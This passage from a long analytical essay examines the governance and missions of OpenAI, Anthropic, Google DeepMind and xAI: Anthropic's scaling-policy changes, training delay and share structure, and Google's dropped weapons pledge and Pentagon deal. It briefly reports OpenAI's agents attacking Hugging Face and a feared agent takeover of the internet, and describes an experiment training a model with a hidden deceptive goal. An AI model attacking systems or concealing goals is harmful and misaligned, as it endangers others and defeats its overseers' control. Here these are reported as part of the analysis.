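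The nuisance claim would survive such a change because it depends on what OpenAI did, not what it said. But OpenAI could bring its mission back into the case as a defence. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that everyone benefits when it tests dangerous models before release, because that is how it learns to make them safe. A judge would then have to weigh that benefit against the harm to Hugging Face and others, and would come closer than Musk's jury did to asking whether OpenAI's work benefits humanity.

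## Anthropic's mission, from caution at the frontier to a stock market listing

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Only the word "responsible" limits how the company does this. One director could cite that word to hold back a finished model for months, while another could argue that waiting would be irresponsible if it let a careless rival take the lead.

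Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. They also believed that leading on safety took more than theory and academic papers, so they would have to build advanced models themselves. By 2023 they were selling a system very similar to OpenAI's.

### The argument for building at the frontier

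A recent statement of their reasoning comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Combined with what Vox reported in 2023, it runs roughly like this:

1. Several organisations can build powerful AI, and some will do so whatever Anthropic decides.
2. How dangerous the technology turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. Researchers need to work with very advanced models to learn how to build them safely.
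4. A leading company can get its rivals to copy careful practices.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by making the race faster.

When Anthropic started, OpenAI and Google were clearly going to build powerful AI with or without it, but Anthropic could still affect how soon they succeed. Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If he is right, closing Anthropic tomorrow would delay progress at the frontier by only a few months. But a close competitor also makes other companies hurry, and nobody can measure how much faster OpenAI works because Anthropic exists.

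Amodei's belief that developers' choices determine the risk is plausible for today's systems. He points to testing safeguards, looking inside a model to see what it is doing, and holding it back when something looks wrong. These choices help only if developers know how to make them well, and it is much less clear that they do for systems far more capable than people. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

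The case for research access is easier to check. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, plan to train a version of Claude with the hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. An experiment like this requires permission to retrain a capable model, and companies rarely give that to outsiders, but the model doesn't need to be the most capable in the world.

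Amodei has since added an argument about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight. His argument was a good reason to keep building until the models were worth studying, but it is a much weaker reason to build the next one quickly now that they are.

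There is some evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Outsiders can't check these conversations, but they can see that other developers adopted versions of Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, and that OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. A leading company's example can also do harm, because rivals find it easier to weaken a rule after the leader has weakened its own.

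The hardest question is whether all this outweighs the harm of a faster race. Amodei admits "a real tension", because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but the record can't show what would have happened without Anthropic.

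He concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for having a careful company near the front of the race than for having one in first place.

### What Anthropic promised about speed

At first Anthropic tried to stay slightly behind the frontier. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers only once the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed.

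A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Several people then said Anthropic's leaders had led them to expect something different. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, said he had understood that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

The written record doesn't settle this dispute. *Core Views* describes an aim and a habit, but does not promise that Anthropic will never release the best model available. Several people have similar recollections, so Anthropic's leaders probably did say something like this, but nobody can now establish whether they meant it as a promise or as a description of current plans. If that impression helped attract investors and recruits, the company benefited from a commitment that no one could enforce.

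In September 2023, Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and required safeguards for each level. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became too powerful for the safeguards it had. The condition didn't mention competitors, so in principle Anthropic would have had to stop even if OpenAI pulled ahead.

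The newsletter relays a critic's claim that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect part of the board.

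Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the safety work it plans to do, and Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company probably could not achieve the security needed for the most dangerous models.

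These are serious reasons, which someone who cared only about Anthropic's purpose could accept. But Anthropic could have given them in 2023, when it already had competitors, and it made the pledge anyway. Suppose its safeguards fall six months behind its models while its nearest rival is two months behind Anthropic. The original policy would require Anthropic to stop training, but under the new one it could continue by arguing that two months is not a significant lead. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may not arise often.

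OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival is ahead, whereas Anthropic's promise applies when Anthropic itself is ahead. In a close race, neither company would have to stop, though each could say it had a policy for stopping.

### The September essay

Seven months after removing the pledge, Amodei wrote that AI developers had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, which alarmed him. He thought that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly might take over much of the internet.

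Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic promised to take only the first of the three steps by itself. It justified the other two by arguing, as in version 3.0, that a company that slows down alone may lose its place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder as saying that companies should also set voluntary standards together, because passing laws takes time.

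In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto described other readers who saw the essay as marketing for the share sale, and some who thought pacing was nowhere near enough. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it.

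Amodei's change of mind is more credible than one based on private judgement because his two reasons concern events that other people can examine. The share sale gave him a motive to look responsible, but he could have looked responsible without calling for limits on his own product.

### The delayed training run

Amodei went further in the November essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. This moved the start of *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and better training in how the model should behave. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will delay further if it isn't satisfied in January.

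Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects have continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

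*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are so close together. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic could give up as much progress in those six weeks as it would have made in about twelve weeks a year earlier.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had "recently" delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. It described the delay to them as a commercial risk, and five weeks later Amodei presented it to the public as an example to the industry. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

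Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Its complaint about verification may become less important, since Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm the dates and whether the safety work was finished. Its point about products is stronger. If a company postpones a future model while selling its current ones, most of the harm to its business comes later, and may never come if its rivals slow down too.

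Anthropic is also testing a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people a chance to examine a new model before it helps design the next one. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security research during that time, but somebody at the company has to decide which projects qualify, and many could count as both safety research and work that makes models more capable. For example, teaching a model to find software flaws might help it repair them or exploit them.

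Amodei asks for a much longer wait in law, of about 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News describes the rest of his proposals:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders it had licensed, would test the models and could have them blocked if the danger to society was unacceptable.
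- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Officials could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says developers should remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the AI rules.

The voluntary 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period he would impose on everyone, which suggests how much Anthropic thinks it can do alone. Anthropic's managers and directors currently decide what "responsible development" requires. Under the proposed law, an official could overrule them before training began. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect established companies, and expensive testing may well do that. But a company that wanted only that protection would have little reason to ask for an official who could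 halt its own training runs.

### "Company Purpose" in the prospectus

Anthropic had to explain its purpose to potential investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. It calls the commitment to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose". The phrase appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

Anthropic also warns, in a passage the newspaper quotes, that "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Such warnings are standard in prospectuses, and no honest company could guarantee that AI will benefit humanity. But the warning makes it harder for a shareholder to complain later that Anthropic promised a result. Even without it, the purpose is so broad that a shareholder would struggle to show that Anthropic had failed.

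Other warnings give the directors more freedom to be cautious. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic tells investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. A shareholder who bought after reading this warning will have a weaker complaint if the company holds back a profitable model.

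The Los Angeles Times' columnist found it remarkable that a company selling shares would mention the possible extinction of humanity. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down in the same document. He writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both reactions make sense, because ordinary prospectuses contain nothing like this, but Amodei's essays say a good deal more about the danger.

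Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would limit its pace at the frontier only if the whole industry did. Its delay to pre-training was already a small exception. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. In September Amodei had written that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants AI to do much of the research while people keep control of it, which is roughly the purpose of Amodei's proposed waiting periods. But an investor could reasonably expect the company to go as fast as the rules allow, even though Amodei's essay could lead readers to expect it to hesitate.

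### Trustees, founders and a costly safety measure

Anthropic divides power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, with 49.9% of the vote in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
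| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair is Neil Shah, who works in global health. The seven founders each have one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct its share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

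The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven board members, but this is true only on paper. According to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors directly, and shareholders elect three, which in practice means that the founders do. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on the committee.

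Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, but its safety staff want four more months to fix a weakness that attackers could use. The delay would cost $8 billion in sales. If Amodei agrees, he can hold the model back unless a majority of the board overrules him. Public investors could not help the board do so, because the founders could outvote all other shareholders combined and keep three friendly directors in place.

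Suppose Amodei wants to release the model at once. The trust's three directors vote to delay it, the three the founders elected vote to release it, and the seventh director has to decide. If the seventh votes for release, the model goes on sale. The trustees can replace their own three directors, but they will still have only three votes. To replace the seventh, they would need the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

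If the seventh director votes for the delay instead, the cautious side wins, and the same majority could dismiss Amodei if he refused to obey. The trust cannot dismiss him directly. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, presumably through the employees' special shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff could also resign, but they would have a formal vote on some matters too.

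Directors owe their duties to the company, not to the founders or trustees who chose them, so the founders' directors might vote for the delay. Still, this structure is much better at protecting cautious founders from impatient investors than at protecting the public if the founders themselves become impatient. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point. It can't make everyday decisions, and trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

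The Los Angeles Times columnist is unsure what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a harsher view, that Anthropic's governance is weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The claim about investor influence is less convincing now that ordinary investors can never outvote the founders.

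Anthropic argues in its prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their record partly supports this claim. Amodei says the company held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. The founders have also stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one, as SpaceX has largely done with Musk.

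They also have a lot of money at stake, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including some options. At Anthropic's sale price of $83 a share, his holding was worth about $20 billion. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper, but under the pledge he would have kept only about $400 million of that. The pledge therefore reduces his financial reason to hurry but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't affect any wish to win or sincere belief that Anthropic has to be in front.

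The founders' control will last until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which will slow any hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. He thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not designed for AI safety. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, the trustees will get their full authority after the most important decisions have been made.

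### The listing

Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft filing on 1 June. It set the final share price on 18 November and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. It had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion. About 956 million of these were new shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion.

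Technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks managing the sale also had an option to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The first public trade was at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, counting shares due to employees and others.

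On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, arguing that the money put Anthropic in a stronger position to do the right thing. Gadinis sees another benefit, because a listed company has to answer more questions in public.

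Sarah Kreps of Cornell thinks the real test of Anthropic's mission will come when public benefit becomes expensive. She asks whether the company will loosen its safeguards if customers turn to Chinese models that answer almost any question. The founders can ignore a falling share price for a long time, since nobody can vote them out, but they still have to pay suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it must pay for several of its largest deals even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

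About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford to keep a model off the market for a few months. The other $825 billion is more than twelve years of sales at the same rate. Anthropic needs to grow quickly to pay it, and a long pause would make that growth much harder.

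## Google DeepMind and xAI, broad missions inside ordinary companies

OpenAI answers to a nonprofit foundation, and trustees with no financial stake elect part of Anthropic's board. Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable body to protect their missions. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence and did not get it, while xAI started with a special legal status and gave it up. Both now belong to ordinary corporations, so comparing their conduct with that of OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of what the special structures achieve.

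### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. An interviewer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) recalled its original vision as "solve intelligence and then solve everything else". That describes a scientific task, without mentioning care or who should benefit. The current mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", adds the word "responsibly" and names humanity as the beneficiary. OpenAI, by contrast, removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. But DeepMind's new mission is no easier to test than the old one. Google DeepMind describes its role as acting "in service of society's needs and expectations", without saying who decides what society expects.

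After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory tried to involve outsiders in its oversight and invited Musk and Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, quotes a passage saying that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then made use of what they had heard. They became early backers of OpenAI, which angered Hassabis. He had hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team.

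DeepMind's managers also negotiated with Google for legal independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) says they proposed a partial spinout and a structure used by nonprofit groups. The forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes a report in The Verge that they believed such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that the idea made no sense after the money it had invested. Its parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021, and Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

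Google's reply was reasonable for an owner. When DeepMind's founders sold their company, they also gave up the authority to interpret its mission, and afterwards they could only ask for some of that authority back. OpenAI's founders kept the nonprofit in control when they took Microsoft's money in 2019, so OpenAI later had to negotiate with two attorneys general before it could restructure. Google could turn DeepMind down without any official's permission because DeepMind was not a charity with assets to protect.

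In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the combined laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility chair the council. Both work for the company whose projects they review, though they may well take the job seriously.

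Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu telling staff that the mission "does not change" and that the laboratory must work "with absolute intention and velocity". Engineers interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) saw the change as a further loss of independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But Pichai, who runs Google on behalf of Alphabet's shareholders, now has the final say if DeepMind's staff disagree about what the mission requires.

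### The list of things Google would not build

Google's AI principles used to set the most exact limits on DeepMind's work. Their famous precedent was "Don't Be Evil", the motto in Google's 2004 prospectus. It was almost useless for settling disputes, since nobody who proposes a project thinks it is evil. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) describes the motto as "dead and buried" for about seven years. That is slightly too strong, because in 2018 Google cut it from the opening of its code of conduct but left it in the last sentence.

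The same year, Google tried to be more specific. It had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and dozens resigned, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI principles days later. Google called them "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions, and claimed they were consistent with the long-term outlook of its founders' 2004 letter. Alongside seven general objectives, it listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

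- technologies likely to cause "overall harm";
- weapons, and anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These limits had gaps. Google allowed itself to proceed with a risky technology if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The list may not even have excluded Project Maven, because software that picks out objects in drone footage is mainly for surveillance, even if an officer later uses the results to choose a target. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for following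 the principles, apart from making them public. Still, unlike "benefit humanity", the list contained a sentence that ruled out missile guidance contracts, which an employee who objected to one could have cited.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the new text, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with user goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google kept the reference to human rights but replaced a ban with a procedure. The mention of user goals is also awkward, because a military user's goals may include injuring people.

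Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the revision in a blog post. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights, according to Fortune (2025). The post did not mention the promises Google had dropped. Massachusetts senator Ed Markey objected in his office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a "vague" commitment to pursue AI responsibly. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

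Someone who cared only about humanity could accept part of Google's argument. If authoritarian governments are going to build AI weapons anyway, helping democratic ones defend themselves might do more good than refusing. But Google could have made an exception to the weapons item for certain governments and kept the other three items. The argument doesn't explain why it also dropped its promise about surveillance. That promise covered only surveillance that broke international norms, so keeping it would have been consistent with Google's view that democracies should lead because they respect human rights.

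Google never changed its mission sentence, but it reworded the principles attached to the mission, which gave it room to reinterpret the mission. It could do this in a day, without notifying a regulator or asking anyone outside the company.

### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the contract's main safeguard, that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Another clause gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety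 filters when the government asks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google called the contract an extension of an existing agreement and said it still opposed the uses named in the safeguard.

The 2018 list might not have prevented this. Google could have argued that Gemini is a general-purpose product whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The surveillance item would have been harder to avoid, because surveillance can be legal under a government's own laws and still violate international norms. Google could hardly have promised to keep its AI out of such surveillance while giving up any right to stop it.

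Without the list, employees had to argue from the mission. More than 600 of them wrote to Pichai, "We want to see AI benefit humanity", and asked him to refuse all classified work because Google would be unable to see how the Pentagon used its models. This is a good practical argument, but Pichai could agree with the quoted sentence and still approve the contract, and Google signed it the same day. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, wrote that the deal violated Google's older motto, "don't be evil".

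Employees were the effective check on Google in 2018, when roughly 4,000 of them signed the petition against Project Maven. In 2026 far fewer signed, and most of Google's competitors had already accepted similar terms. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reports that Hassabis insists Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Hassabis could defend that claim for the general commitment to human rights, but not for the list. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told Bloomberg that Google had responded to staff concerns by encouraging people to trust its leaders, and that "it's all left very broad". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned too.

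Some London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Nolan traces it to the February 2025 revision and calls it the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Even if the union wins recognition by law, Google would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, as British law requires, and not over military contracts.

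### xAI's two purposes

Musk said publicly that xAI's purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe, but when he incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation (the state's version of a public benefit corporation), its legal purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This phrase closely follows the definition of public benefit in Nevada's statute and is not specific to AI. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that the law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report.

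xAI ended this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own departure from a public purpose. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays CNBC's account, which drew on state records. Hardly anyone noticed at the time. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, and CNBC found that Musk's own lawyer had described it that way in court filings in May 2025. The change became widely known only later that year. A legal advocacy group that had found the records accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

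The status does not seem to have constrained xAI much while it lasted. According to CNBC, the company never published an impact report, and nobody forced it to. It is therefore hard to say what the public lost when xAI dropped the status in May 2024, beyond a promise the company had not been keeping. The episode shows how easily owners can drop a special status when no outside body has to agree. The change went unreported for about a year. OpenAI, by contrast, spent nearly a year in talks with two states over its restructuring.

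The merger with SpaceX in February 2026 made xAI part of an ordinary corporation that Musk controls. He had once worried about Google controlling powerful AI. The *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* describes this worry as strange to read about now that his own AI company is part of a "trillion dollar conglomerate".

xAI's goal of understanding the universe seems to rule out few strategies, if any. The company could publish its discoveries or keep them secret, since the mission doesn't specify who should understand the universe. It could race for answers, or pause for ten years because the universe will still be there to study. It could sell its models to the Pentagon, which it has done, and use the income for research. The goal is even compatible with terrible harm to people, as long as someone or something keeps learning.

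Musk has argued that an AI system built to be curious about the universe would want to preserve humanity, because people are more interesting than empty planets. But biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them, so curiosity does not guarantee good treatment.

xAI's mission does rule out giving up research to make money from advertising, and training models to repeat claims that its staff know to be false. Outsiders can compare a model's answers with the evidence, so the second limit is easier to check than anything in "benefit humanity". But it protects people only from falsehoods, and a model can also do a lot of harm while giving accurate answers.

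### Comparing conduct

The Pentagon gave all four developers roughly the same choice within a few months. Google and xAI, the two inside ordinary corporations, accepted classified work for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, did too. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems, which Google did not, so OpenAI's terms may have been somewhat stricter, but on the main decision it acted more like Google than like Anthropic.

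One refusal can't show that a special structure makes a company more careful. Two of the four companies have special structures, so even if structure had no effect and one company was bound to refuse, there would be a 50% chance that it was one of those two. Including Microsoft and Amazon, which signed similar deals, lowers the chance to one in three. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's trust influenced the refusal.

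Lévesque would expect most of these companies to sign, since she finds that they all end up following the market. But Reuters put such contracts at up to $200 million each, which is less than Alphabet takes in on an average day. Google's directors could have turned that down without much fear of their shareholders. They may have been thinking of larger future government contracts, or agreed with Hassabis that democracies should lead, and neither reason depends much on Google's legal form.

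The people who choose a special structure also tend to differ from those who don't. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Axios quotes him saying that the company might make decisions that are not purely in its financial interests. If it proves more willing than Google to sacrifice profit, the reason could be its legal form, or that Dean wanted to run that kind of company and chose a form to match. The same problem arises with Anthropic's founders.

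Competitive position matters too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, while Pichai told Google's staff that "We have to accelerate". OpenAI's own agents had just attacked another company, while Google was months late with its main model and trying to catch up. The companies' leaders might have taken the opposite positions if their situations had been reversed, so the difference can't simply be attributed to OpenAI's nonprofit.

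Better evidence would come from decisions in which a guardian overruled the managers. OpenAI has at least two possible examples, because the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. Google DeepMind's internal council may also have delayed projects, but there is no comparable public testimony about it, so outsiders can't tell whether its managers made fewer decisions that needed correcting or the council corrected fewer of them.

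## Whether a vague mission invites capture

Google kept its mission sentence when it dropped its promise not to build weapons. OpenAI kept its own sentence while it took on investors, ended their profit cap and extended Microsoft's licence to cover AGI. Critics conclude that the wording is part of the problem, because a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity lets the people in charge read it to their own advantage. Laid out in steps, they argue that:

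1. the mission rules out few strategies;
2. the people who carry it out also decide what it requires;
3. those people gain more from some readings than from others;
4. nobody outside can overrule them;
5. so their reading drifts towards their own interests.

A vague mission can be captured without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a board faces twenty close decisions over ten years, and each time the evidence about what serves humanity is evenly balanced. Directors with nothing to gain would choose the more profitable option about ten times. If their own interests make them choose it 70% of the time, they will choose it about fourteen times, and they could give a respectable reason for each decision.

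### Where the argument comes from

The sociologist Philip Selznick described something similar in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government had created the agency in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Its leaders adopted a doctrine of working with the "grass roots", meaning local people and institutions. They handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose allies in the farm lobby mostly represented better-off farmers. By Selznick's account, these partners then influenced the rest of the agency's work, and it came to oppose a federal programme for poor farmers and retreated from its policy of public ownership of the land around its reservoirs. Throughout, its leaders could truthfully say that they were working with the grass roots, because the doctrine didn't specify which local people and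 institutions it meant.

The agency Selznick studied gave outsiders influence because it needed their support, and its vague doctrine made this easy to justify. This arrangement resembles OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft more than executives enriching themselves.

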